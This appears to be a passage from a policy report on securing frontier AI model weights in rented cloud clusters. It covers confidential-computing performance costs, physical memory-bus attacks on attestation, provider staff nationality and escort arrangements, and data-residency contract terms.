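| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion, tuned | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% | 100 days |
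| Dense, 41 billion, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% | 112 days |

If every step took 13% longer, a 90-day run would take about 12 extra days. To finish on time, the developer would need at least 13% more machines, or 13,000 more accelerators on a cluster of 100,000. This would be expensive, but a developer that seriously feared losing its model might accept it.

The 10% to 13% range that Asad and Grunseid give for training leaves out their FP8 result, a 24% loss. Developers use FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because it normally speeds up arithmetic. In this test FP8 was slower than the 16-bit format even without confidential mode, so the setup was probably not well tuned, and the 24% figure is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would lose. The mechanism behind it is still plausible, because communication takes up a larger share of each step when arithmetic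 is faster, and confidential mode slows communication.

The performance loss is much smaller for inference, which means using a finished model to answer queries. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1% to 3% on well-configured systems. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives 98% of normal performance, a figure that should not be used to budget for training. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also says customers can protect a model without changing its code. The code may run unchanged, but Asad and Grunseid found that a standard inference program on a single GPU lost 34% to 39% of its speed. A patched version lost less than 1%.

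### From one server to a whole cluster

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers, and the GPUs have to exchange results both within and between them. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly and sends the data to a card in another server. Without this technique, called GPUDirect RDMA, a large run would spend much more of its time waiting.

Confidential mode blocks these direct transfers on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Data has to go from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. At each end it crosses the encrypted connection between processor and GPU, which carried about 10 gigabytes a second at best. Adding processor threads did not help, because roughly one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. In a typical cluster of this generation, each GPU has a network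 link of about 50 gigabytes a second, so this route could cut the speed between servers to a fifth of what the link can carry.

The effect on a whole run would depend on how much data crosses between servers and how much of the waiting the software can overlap with other work. Asad and Grunseid's 13% loss is for a single server. They did not measure transfers between servers or the time needed for attestation, so a developer cannot assume that 12,500 servers would lose the same share.

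Checkpoint loading would be less of a problem. If 16,384 GPUs split a 12-terabyte checkpoint, each loads about 0.7 gigabytes. Even at 3.5 gigabytes a second, that transfer would take a fraction of a second over the encrypted connection.

NVIDIA's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, enlarges the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview describes it as the first system to offer confidential computing across an entire rack, with encryption on every connection inside it. It had entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Nine times as many GPUs can now exchange data over NVLink without leaving the protected area, but the cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 racks and a network to connect them.

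NVIDIA is working on that network as well. It scheduled a talk at the Confidential Compute Summit (2026) on a confidential computing system that spans several machines, and on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one unit. NVIDIA also sells network cards that encrypt traffic between racks at up to 800 gigabits a second. In a cloud, the provider usually manages those cards. The encryption protects against someone who taps a cable, but not against a provider that controls the card and therefore its keys.

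A hardware standard called TDISP could solve the problem more completely. It lets a confidential virtual machine check a device, such as a GPU or network card, and then exchange data with it directly over an encrypted connection. If the processor, the GPU, the network card and the device drivers all supported the standard, direct transfers between servers could resume inside the protected area. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for their system. Before planning a confidential run, a developer would want NVIDIA or the provider to demonstrate training across many racks with direct transfers switched on.

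The choice of provider also matters. Tech Edition lists eleven companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, but not AWS, Google or Oracle. Companies missing from the list may still offer such products. Google, for example, has sold confidential virtual machines with a single NVIDIA GPU, though one GPU is too few for frontier training.

Developers who train on Trainium, a chip AWS designed itself, rely mainly on Nitro for protection. In 2024 AWS said it would add end-to-end encryption, including secure communication between devices, on Trainium2 and on servers with Blackwell GPUs. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* reproduces that plan. Amazon promised the same year to combine Nitro, encryption on its cluster network and NVIDIA's Blackwell encryption to protect customers' weights. The 2025 attestation feature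 delivered the part of the plan that ties keys to approved software. AWS did not mention encrypted links between accelerators at that launch, so a developer should get written confirmation of whether the specific server type it plans to rent has them.

Google's Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs Google's models on its own accelerators, called TPUs, inside hardware-isolated environments so that Google's staff cannot read users' requests. The service handles inference for Google's own products, so a company that rents TPUs for training would need Google to commit to similar protection in the contract.

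### Attacks by people who can open the server

Confidential computing is designed for an attacker who controls the software on a server but does not tamper with its electronics. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that do tamper with the electronics. A team led by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device for the Battering RAM attack for about $50. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University spent less than $1,000 on the equipment for each of the other two, WireTap and TEE.fail.

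In all three attacks, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module to observe or redirect the traffic. This requires brief physical access and, generally, administrator control of the server's software. Most thieves would struggle to get both, but a provider's technician could have the physical access and a colleague could have the administrator control. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory. TEE.fail also worked on DDR5, the type used in current servers.

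The processors in these tests were already encrypting their memory. AWS says it always encrypts memory on servers with recent processors, which helps against someone who steals a memory module. But the researchers showed that an attacker who can watch encrypted memory while the processor is using it may still learn secrets.

Breaking attestation is more serious than exposing one server's memory. TEE.fail extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that describes an unprotected machine as a genuine, isolated one. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use the same weakness to get around NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting a real GPU's report on behalf of an unprotected machine. A developer's key server would then release its key to the attacker.

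If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker can get keys by tampering with a second-hand server instead of one in the developer's cluster. The developer can prevent this by recording the identity of every processor and GPU on delivery and refusing keys to any device not on the list. The attacker then has to tamper with a machine in the cluster, where guards and cameras might detect the tampering.

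Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. These positions are defensible, since no chip maker can guard a data center, but they leave physical security to the provider and the facility operator. The attacks targeted the memory attached to the processor. A GPU's main memory is much harder to tap because it is inside the same package as the chip. But the processor's memory can still hold the keys to the checkpoints and pieces of the weights on their way to storage.

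VentureBeat presents the Vera Rubin rack as a way to replace contractual trust in a provider with cryptographic verification. The 2025 attacks are a good reason to want both contractual protections and verification. Verification can rule out many attacks over the network, including by engineers with full control of the management plane. But it is only as reliable as the physical security of the machines that sign the reports, and the developer depends on other companies to secure those machines.

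Nitro has the same dependence. The Nitro Cards share a case and a power supply with the rest of the server, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. NCC Group did not assess the design against an attacker with physical access.

AWS says it limits who can reach its machines. Anyone who wants to enter a data center must specify which part they need to enter, and the permission expires. AWS also requires several people to approve sensitive operations, and it destroys or wipes storage devices before they leave the site. These rules are sensible, but they come from AWS's own description of its procedures, and a developer cannot easily check whether staff follow them.

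These terms are also hard to enforce in a training cluster, because its frequent failures give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers. A useful contract would require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, and a record of which server, when and why. It would also let the developer check the parts in a repaired server against its own list before allowing the server back into the cluster. The developer could compare the records with its own failure log, and ask about any server that someone opened without a logged failure.

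### Weights on a sovereign customer's premises

The physical risk is greatest when a sovereign customer runs a developer's finished model on its own site, as with Claude on AWS AI Factories. MEXC, describing NVIDIA's reference design, calls this a three-way trust problem. The model's owner fears that an administrator will extract the weights, the operator fears malicious code in the workload, and the customer fears for its data.

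Confidential computing lets each side hold a key that the other cannot use. The customer encrypts its documents and prompts with one key, and the developer encrypts the weights with another. Each side's key server releases its key only to a virtual machine running software that both sides have approved. The customer needs to know that this software will not send the prompts out of the building, and the developer needs to know that it will not write readable weights to a disk. Developers may be reluctant to show customers their code, so the two sides may have to agree on an auditor. The slowdown should be small because the workload is inference.

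The machines are a bigger problem. A government that wanted the weights could work on a server for months, in its own building, with help from a state laboratory. AWS's terms for Outposts, an older product that puts AWS equipment on customers' premises, are an example of how a provider handles this. The customer must ensure that only people AWS has designated or permitted touch the equipment, except in an emergency such as a fire. It must also not let anyone tamper with the equipment, and it acknowledges that AWS may have fitted tamper monitoring. The same terms make the customer responsible for physical security and withdraw any AWS commitments that depend on AWS controlling the site (AWS, 2025).

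That allocation suits a customer protecting its own data. But a developer whose weights are on the site needs protection from the party responsible for guarding the machines, among others. If AI Factories contracts follow the same pattern, the developer should ask for tamper alarms that report to it directly and for the right to inspect the equipment without warning.

If an alarm goes off, the developer can refuse to release its key the next time the machine restarts. This stops the customer from using the model on that machine but does not recover weights that someone has already copied. A developer that has doubts about a customer may do better to offer an older model on the site and keep its newest one in buildings where its own provider controls physical access.

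## Limits on the provider's staff by citizenship, residence and clearance

Staff clauses limit who may repair the provider's servers and run its management plane. An AI developer needs some assurance that none of these people will help a thief. No employer can test directly for loyalty, so the clauses mostly rely on facts that are easy to document, such as citizenship or home address.

### What each test screens for

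| Test | What the worker must have | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | A passport from a named country or bloc | Dual citizens, and citizens who live abroad |
| Residence | A lawful home there | Foreign citizens with close ties elsewhere |
| "US person" | US citizenship, permanent residence, or refugee or asylum status | Foreign citizens in the last three groups |
| Physical location | Presence in the country while working | Anyone who travels there, or fakes being there |
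| Employer | A job with a named company | Anyone the company hires |
| Background check | A confirmed identity and work history, and often a clean criminal record | Anyone who has not been caught, or whom a spy recruits later |
| Government clearance | A government's permission to see its secrets | Cleared people who turn, or who lack technical skill |

The term "US person" comes from American export-control law. American tax law uses the same term for a different group, so a contract should state which definition applies.

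Residence and location mainly determine which courts and police can reach a worker. Citizenship is a rough guide to the risk that a worker's home government will order them to cooperate. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. A citizenship test reduces that risk but does much less against bribery. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who sold American secrets to Moscow for years, were both US citizens with high-level clearances.

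Location is probably the easiest of these facts to fake. According to the US indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer later convicted of stealing AI secrets, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China. In Arizona, Christina Chapman ran dozens of laptops in her home so that North Korean workers, hired under false identities, would seem to log in from the United States. A provider therefore needs better evidence than a badge record or an internet address. It could, for example, allow privileged logins only from workstations in an office where a manager can see who is using them.

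### The ESCA's staff clause

The ESCA combines three of these tests. AWS warrants that only "AWS European Sovereign Cloud Staff" operate the services and computing infrastructure, provide support, and control the technical systems that hold customers' content. These staff must work for an AWS entity registered in the EU, be EU residents or EU citizens, and be in the EU while working. Unlike a rule that admits only EU citizens, this definition can include EU residents who are citizens of other countries, and it excludes EU citizens while they work outside the EU.

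| Worker | ESCA | Same clause, EU citizens only |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian citizen living in Berlin, employed by AWS in Germany | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| French-American dual citizen living in Paris, employed by AWS in Luxembourg | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| The same person, logging in from Boston | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| German citizen living in Potsdam, employed by a staffing agency | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

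The employment condition is quite strict, since AWS would be in breach if an agency worker operated the infrastructure, even if that worker were a German citizen living in Brandenburg. But the ESCA does not define "operate", so a manufacturer's technician who replaces a network switch might not count as operating the infrastructure. AWS accepts responsibility for breaches that its subcontractors cause, but the technician might not count as a subcontractor either, because the ESCA uses that term only for outside companies that take on a material portion of AWS's obligations. A developer would want the clause to cover anyone who touches a server or can log in to one.

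The condition on location is looser and allows work from anywhere in the EU, including a home office. The security annex requires two-factor authentication for remote work and commits AWS to review access privileges at least every quarter. It also requires a background check on each employee that is "reasonable and appropriate" for the person's position, where the law permits and as far as government authorities make records available. The annex sets no minimum for these checks, so a customer cannot tell how many years back AWS looks.

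Before the launch, Amazon announced that it would go further and hire only EU citizens to run the cloud. The new rule covers people who control day-to-day operations, including data center access, technical support and customer service. Amazon wanted all operators to have "enduring ties to the EU", and promised to find other jobs for employees who did not qualify. A mixed team of residents and citizens would run the cloud during the transition, for which Amazon published no end date. The ESCA still accepts residents, so a customer would have no claim under it if the transition stalled.

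Neither rule covers the people who write the software. AWS says in its design paper that its global teams will continue to develop the services, and that European operators will be able to consult specialists elsewhere about difficult faults. Some operational data, such as internal system metrics, leaves the EU partly so that those specialists can give better advice. An engineer in Seattle could study the metrics and recommend a command for a colleague in Germany to run. AWS would be keeping its promise, because the person operating the service would be in Germany.

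How safe this is depends on whether the colleague understands the command. In the ESCA's continuity clause, AWS promises that the European staff will have the knowledge and experience to run the services independently if the cloud is cut off from the rest of the world. AWS wrote this commitment for a different purpose, but it is useful here because staff who can run the services independently should also be able to recognize most bad advice.

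### Data Guardian and supervised logins

Microsoft allows more access from abroad in its ordinary European regions, but has someone in Europe supervise it. When it announced Data Guardian in June 2025, Microsoft described roughly this process:

1. An engineer outside Europe asks to log in to a system that stores or processes European customers' data.
2. A person who lives in Europe approves or refuses the request.
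3. If the request is approved, that person watches the session as it happens.
4. The system records the session in a tamper-evident ledger, a log in which any later alteration would show.

The outside partner that now supervises these logins has less reason than Microsoft's own staff to overlook something embarrassing to Microsoft. But the partner's staff probably know less about Microsoft's internal systems, so they may approve commands that a Microsoft engineer would have questioned.

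A competent supervisor should notice an engineer copying two terabytes of weights, but would find it much harder to notice a small change to a network rule that would let an accomplice copy them the following week. Supervising logins also does little to control software updates, which usually reach servers through an automated release system without anyone logging in.

### The "digital escort" case

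The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted the department's cloud business, but many of the engineers who maintained its cloud worked in China, India and Europe. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft considered it too expensive to hire and clear American engineers just for government systems. It instead hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who would supervise the foreign engineers and carry out their instructions. The department relied on these escorts for nearly a decade without most of its leaders knowing.

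In an online chat with the escort, the engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's systems, which held the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

Most escorts could not judge the commands they were pasting. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the advertisement listed most technical skills as "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military and still had clearances from their service. One told ProPublica that they and their colleagues assumed the commands were safe but did not really know. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would not recognize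 a malicious script if it had a harmless name. The manager who recruited escorts around 2016 warned Microsoft that people on such low pay would not have the "right eyes" for the work.

Microsoft formally complied with the citizenship rule but defeated its purpose, because an engineer in China decided what the American at the keyboard typed.

Microsoft said that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, that escorts received specific training, and that the government had approved the arrangement. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, pointed to audit logs and other safeguards and called the remaining risk minimal. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, said the engineers only advised authorized administrators. The engineers did lack direct access, but that is little protection, because a pasted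 command can copy data or open a way in for someone else. The logs are a better argument, provided that someone who understood the commands was reading them. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China misused the arrangement.

The claim of approval rests on a security plan dated 28 February 2025 that Microsoft submitted to DISA. ProPublica obtained a copy. A few paragraphs headed "Escorted Access", about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, explained that a screened operator would accompany any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. The plan did not mention China, that these people included foreign citizens working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. DISA accepted it. When ProPublica asked about the escorts a few months later, a press officer contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and found nobody who knew of them.

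The third-party assessment that the government requires had not prevented this. The provider chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft used Kratos, and says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee claimed that Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos "vehemently denies". Kratos said its job is to determine whether a provider has documented its controls accurately. It would not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan, or whether its assessors knew that "non-screened" could mean foreign.

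*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, approved another large Microsoft product even though its own evaluators had complained in 2024 about missing security documentation. An AI developer should not take a government authorization as evidence of who can log in to its machines.

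### New rules for the Pentagon's cloud

Within three days of ProPublica publishing its investigation in July 2025, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. It announced similar steps for a separate cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, where ProPublica found that Microsoft had also relied on escorts. In August, according to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code and ordered a new third-party audit.

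Hegseth had written that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the department's systems. The department's September rules were milder. According to ProPublica, they ban staff from adversarial countries but let other foreign engineers work under escort. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Providers must log the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer, along with the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

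ProPublica reports that a December 2025 law requires the Defense Secretary to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "direct or indirect" access to the department's cloud systems. The word "indirect" should cover an engineer who dictates commands to an escort.

Accounts of the law disagree about whether it bans people by citizenship or by location. Representative Elise Stefanik (2025), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, proposed banning citizens of "a foreign country of concern", even under an American's supervision. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes the final provision, section 1692, in nearly the same terms. But Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically in certain countries. A ban by citizenship would cover a Chinese citizen working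 in Seattle, while a ban by location would instead cover an American working in Shanghai. A developer that wants to borrow the rule should work from the statute and decide whether to exclude people by citizenship or by location.

The law also required a briefing to the congressional defense committees by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years, covering security incidents and how well the controls work. No findings from the briefings or the audit appear to be public. In mid-2026 the Pentagon told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

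### Writing a clause that covers the right people

John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, described the escort affair as a failure to ask the vendor the perfect question, "with every conceivable prohibited condition spelled out". No customer can think of every condition. A safer contract would require the provider to list every role, employer and country from which anyone can reach the cluster or direct work on it, and would treat any unlisted access as a breach. The developer would also have a specific statement to rely on if the list turned out to be false.

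AWS told ProPublica that it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Oracle similarly ruled out Chinese support for its federal customers. Both statements would still be true if engineers in India were dictating commands to escorts. Google gave a more complete answer, saying that it had no digital escort program and that the people supporting its sensitive systems met the government's requirements on location, citizenship and clearance.

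A clause for a training cluster would need to deal with at least five groups:

- Escorts. "Access" should include telling another person what to type and watching their screen. The escort should understand the system well enough to refuse a command, and should have the authority to do so.
- Contractors. The tests should apply to everyone who does the work, whoever employs them.
- Equipment vendors. Technicians from chip and server makers visit often when hardware fails often. A qualified employee of the provider should accompany them, and any connection through which a vendor can diagnose faults remotely should be off until the developer agrees to a session.
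- Remote support. Support staff can receive sensitive data without ever logging in. A crash dump, which is a copy of a machine's memory at the moment it failed, could contain part of the weights. The developer should approve each dump before it leaves the cluster.
- Code authors. A citizenship test is unrealistic for this group. NVIDIA develops much of its networking equipment in Israel, for instance, and every large provider has programmers in many countries. The developer can ask instead that a second engineer review each change, that the provider keep a record of both names, and that updates go to a few test machines before they reach the cluster.

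The Pentagon's rule on logs is also worth copying, because the developer could check the logged commands against its own failure log, just as it could check the records of opened servers.

### Whether a private customer can ask for one nationality

In the United States, a provider would probably break the law by hiring only US citizens to work on a developer's cluster, even if the developer demanded it. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. 1324b) forbids employers with more than three employees to reject or dismiss a protected person because of their citizenship status. Protected people include US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not workers on temporary visas.

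The act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, or where the Attorney General decides that the restriction is essential for doing business with a government. The Defense Department's rules can therefore justify a restriction that a private customer's contract cannot. Employers may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen, but this does not let them exclude noncitizens from the start.

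Many employers have wrongly assumed that export controls give them an excuse. Those controls restrict the release of certain technology to foreign persons, but "US persons" are free to receive it, and that term includes the same permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum whom the act protects. The Justice Department has reached several settlements over this mistake:

- Clifford Chance, a law firm, paid $132,000 in 2018 after it limited a document review project to US citizens and excluded even those with a second nationality.
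- Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 over job advertisements that specified citizenship status.
- General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023, partly because it had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport before they could start work.

These sums are trivial compared with the price of a training cluster, but a provider's lawyers will still not want to sign a clause that invites such a case. Enforcement varies with the administration. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, and dropped the case in 2025. The government can also impose restrictions of its own, as it did with an export order on foreign nationals in June 2026.

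The act covers hiring and firing but not the assignment of existing staff. A provider could therefore choose citizens from its current workforce for a developer's cluster with less risk under this act, but the act would apply if it recruited new people for that team. Other laws do cover assignments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, so a clause excluding staff "of Chinese origin" would be unlawful even if they were all American citizens. Some courts have also read an older civil rights law, section 1981, to protect noncitizens from discrimination by private employers.

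A "US persons" clause carries much less legal risk than a citizens-only clause, and a requirement to work inside the United States carries even less. Neither excludes a permanent resident whom a foreign government can pressure through family in that country.

EU law protects workers from nationality discrimination mainly when they are EU citizens. Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans such discrimination between workers from different member states, and the Court of Justice held in *Angonese* (2000) that the ban binds private employers. A customer therefore could not normally require German staff and exclude French citizens. A rule that admits all EU citizens and excludes everyone else is easier to defend, because the EU's directive on racial equality does not cover different treatment based on nationality. It still carries some risk, because another directive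 gives long-term residents from outside the EU equal access to most jobs, and national laws differ. Belgium, for example, bans discrimination by nationality. Amazon compares its citizens-only policy to hiring practice in EU institutions, but those institutions are public employers with their own staff regulations, so the comparison does not settle whether a private company may do the same.

In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. A British-only hiring rule is therefore direct discrimination unless an exception applies, such as a genuine requirement of the job or a proportionate measure to safeguard national security. A private developer could argue that its weights matter to national security, but it would have a much stronger case if the government had already said so. In some relationships the act also makes it unlawful to instruct someone else to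 discriminate, so the customer may share the legal risk with the provider.

Customers' wishes are a poor defense in any of these places. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian garage-door installer said publicly that the company would not hire immigrants because its customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice treated the statement itself as direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had complained.

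### Who can get a security clearance

A security clearance involves a deeper investigation than most employers could carry out, but a private company can't grant or buy one. In the United States, the government clears people only when they need access to classified information. Their employer must first have a facility clearance, which requires sponsorship by a government agency or an already cleared contractor. Companies may not build up a pool of cleared employees for possible later use. Noncitizens cannot hold a full clearance, although the government occasionally gives limited access to a noncitizen with rare expertise.

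The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so technicians on an ordinary training cluster have no need that would justify a clearance, however valuable the weights are. An AI developer with a classified government contract can get clearances for people who work on that contract, but not for everyone who repairs its servers. Similarly, people in the United Kingdom cannot apply for vetting on their own and need a sponsor with a government-related reason. Proposed AI security standards that set tiers of staff vetting, such as SL5, have to work around the same obstacle.

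The large American providers employ cleared people for their government regions, and a developer could ask for some of them. But the provider would be short of such people, and its government customers would come first. Requiring a clearance would also in practice exclude non-citizens, without a government contract to justify doing so. And as the escort case showed, a clearance is not evidence of technical skill.

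Private vetting is more realistic. With a worker's consent, and within local limits on the use of criminal and financial records, a provider can confirm identity and employment history, ask about outside business interests, and repeat the checks every year or two. Few providers would do this for every technician, but only a small number of people should be able to push firmware to a whole cluster or approve an exception to its access rules. Reducing that number and having the provider vet those people thoroughly will probably protect a developer more than a citizenship requirement would.

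## Keeping data in a named place, and checking that it stays there

A data residency term may restrict only where data is stored, though buyers often assume it covers more. A provider's promise to store a file in Germany may still allow its engineers to read the file from another continent, or a server abroad to work on a temporary copy.

A residency term can cover any of four things:

- Storage: where files sit when nothing is using them, which contracts call "at rest".
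- Processing: where computers work on the data.
- Remote viewing: where the provider's staff may be when they look at it.
- Metadata and telemetry. Metadata is information about the data, such as file names and permissions. Telemetry is what the provider's systems record about their own operation, such as traffic and errors.

When GPUs are scarce, data stored in one place can easily end up being processed in another. Customers of Microsoft's Copilot for Security can let Microsoft run their prompts wherever it has GPUs free. According to Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data*, prompts and responses may then leave the EU for processing, although Microsoft still stores the customer's data in the EU.

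The location of model weights matters mainly because it determines who guards the building and which courts and police have power over it. Location does little to stop a network intruder, who can copy files from anywhere.

### What the ESCA keeps in the EU

In the ESCA, AWS commits not to move or copy customers' content outside the EU. Processing content abroad would require sending it there, so the clause covers processing as well as storage. AWS also states that its personnel outside the EU have no technical means of accessing content. This expressly includes European staff while they are abroad, so an engineer from Potsdam should lose access during a trip to Seattle.

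Both commitments also cover customer-created metadata, which includes permissions, tags, resource identifiers and system configurations. In AWS's example, images stored in S3 are content, while their names, labels and access permissions are metadata. For an AI developer, the weights would be content, and the list of engineers who may open them would be metadata. That list deserves protection too, because a thief could use it to work out whose account to steal.

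AWS's ordinary regions have looser rules. AWS's *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs* does not count tags, identifiers and permissions as customer content. AWS also allows its staff remote access when necessary to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law.

The ESCA does not restrict AWS's own operational data, which may leave the EU for capacity planning, performance monitoring and security work. System metrics should not contain weights, but over several months they could reveal how many accelerators a developer uses and when a run stalls or ends. That information would interest a competitor and help a thief decide when to try to steal the weights.

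The ESCA allows AWS to move content abroad to comply with a binding government order or on the customer's instruction. The second exception is broad because a customer instructs AWS largely through the settings it chooses. The data-processing annex makes this explicit for personal data, and AWS would probably argue the same for weights. AWS would therefore be following an instruction if a developer's engineer mistakenly sent backups to another continent, or if an intruder did so with the engineer's password.

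AWS would not breach the residency clause either if a thief took weights out of the EU without its help, because AWS would not have moved them. The developer would have to rely on the security clause, in which AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures".

The area is also large enough that AWS could move weights from Brandenburg to Portugal without breaching the ESCA's main residency clause. The annex ties only personal data to the region that the customer chose. In its FAQs, AWS makes the same promise for all customer content, and says external auditors verified it for the German government's C5 security attestation. A developer should check that its signed agreement contains that broader promise. Even that promise would not confine data to a single site, because AWS builds each region from several groups of data centers, called availability zones, which can be up to about 100 km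 apart.

A customer cannot check directly whether AWS has copied a file elsewhere, so it depends on audits. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises independent audits of the European Sovereign Cloud, with reports that customers can download. The auditor uses criteria that AWS set in its own Sovereign Reference Framework. The audits can test the controls that should stop data from leaving the EU, but they cannot prove that no copy has left.

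### One Microsoft and one Google commitment

In its *Overview of the EU Data Boundary*, Microsoft promises to store and process Customer Data in the EU or in Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Customer Data means data that customers provide to Microsoft by using the service. This excludes resource names and technical settings but probably includes a checkpoint saved to Microsoft's storage. AWS's definition is clearer on checkpoints because it names computational results.

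The boundary does not stop staff elsewhere from viewing the data. Microsoft says its engineers and contractors may, in rare cases, need remote access to repair a service when automated tools cannot. They get temporary approval and must use locked-down workstations that cannot connect to removable drives. European privacy law treats such viewing as a transfer, even though the data stays on a European server. For many services, customers can use a feature called Customer Lockbox to require their own approval for each access, in addition to Data Guardian's supervision.

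Microsoft also brings together security logs from around the world, mainly in the United States, after replacing personal details with codes. In rare cases, its security investigators may also transfer some Customer Data. Centralizing the logs benefits customers because it makes attacks spread over several continents easier to recognize.

These exceptions change over time. Most of the 2023 and 2024 entries in Microsoft's published change log describe services moving inside the boundary. But three of the four entries from October 2025 to April 2026 describe additional transfers, two of them for AI services. A developer that accepts the documentation "as updated" could face a new exception halfway through a training run.

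Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* require Google to store a customer's data at rest only in the region the customer chooses, except that Google may copy it to any of its other regions in the same country for backup, reliability, debugging, support, maintenance or security. A developer that chose Iowa could therefore have copies in Oregon or South Carolina.

In a separate clause, Google also promises to keep machine-learning processing in a chosen "multi-region", a defined set of regions, but only for listed services. Google Cloud's published list includes most of its managed platform for building AI models, but not Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines and is only on the list for storage. These clauses therefore don't commit Google to any training location for a developer that rents machines and runs its own training software, as frontier developers generally do. In practice,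 Google could hardly move a large cluster's work without the customer noticing, but a short job on a few servers would be easier to move.

Google's Managed Lustre is on neither list, although a developer might well save checkpoints there. Google also excludes services still in preview, so the usual location terms may not cover a storage product that a developer tries before its general release.

| | ESCA | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Google's data location clauses |
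|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | EU | EU and four neighboring countries, with exceptions | Chosen region, with copies elsewhere in the country |
| Processing | EU | As for storage | Chosen multi-region, for listed AI services only |
| Viewing by staff | Only from inside the EU | Possible from outside | No limit |
| Customer's names and settings | EU | Not Customer Data | Not covered |
| Provider's telemetry | May leave the EU | Security logs mainly in the US | Not covered |

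Google warns customers not to put confidential information in project names and similar fields. This is good advice with any provider, because a storage folder named after an unreleased model could reveal the model's existence to people who have no access to the weights.

### Terms for a training cluster

A term such as "in the EU" or "in Germany" may be enough for a ministry, but an AI developer cannot tell from it how well each copy of its weights is guarded. The contract should name the building where anything that might contain readable weights is kept.

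Ordinary replication spreads checkpoints across several buildings. S3's standard storage keeps each file in at least three availability zones so that a fire in one data center does not destroy it. A developer may therefore have inspected the building that houses its accelerators without ever seeing those that store its checkpoints. It could use storage that keeps data in one zone, or have the provider list every building that may hold a copy.

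Backups need a different compromise, because a fire could destroy both the original and a backup kept in the same building. If the developer encrypts backups before they leave the cluster and keeps the key outside the provider's cloud, the location of the encrypted copy matters much less. The contract may then only need to name a region and a date by which the provider must delete each backup.

The ESCA has a gap in how it covers failed drives. AWS promises to erase or destroy storage media before "final disposal", but sending a drive to its manufacturer for repair or a warranty claim is arguably not disposal. The promise also applies to Customer Data, which the data-processing annex limits to personal data. A developer would want the contract to include AWS's stated practice of wiping or destroying devices before they leave the site. A drive that no longer responds to commands may be impossible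 to wipe, so the contract should require the provider to destroy it in the building and record its serial number.

Model weights in a crash dump can change contractual category when the dump is sent to technical support. Microsoft treats everything a customer supplies for support as Professional Services Data, not Customer Data. It promises to store this data in the boundary but not to process it there, and Azure customers must change a setting to get the storage promise. If a support engineer passes a case to the product team, the case data may go to a data center outside the boundary. A developer that attaches a dump to a support ticket could therefore send part of its model abroad without Microsoft breaking any promise. The contract should require dumps to stay in the building and the provider's engineers to examine them there. If the developer approves a transfer, the approval should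 name the destination.

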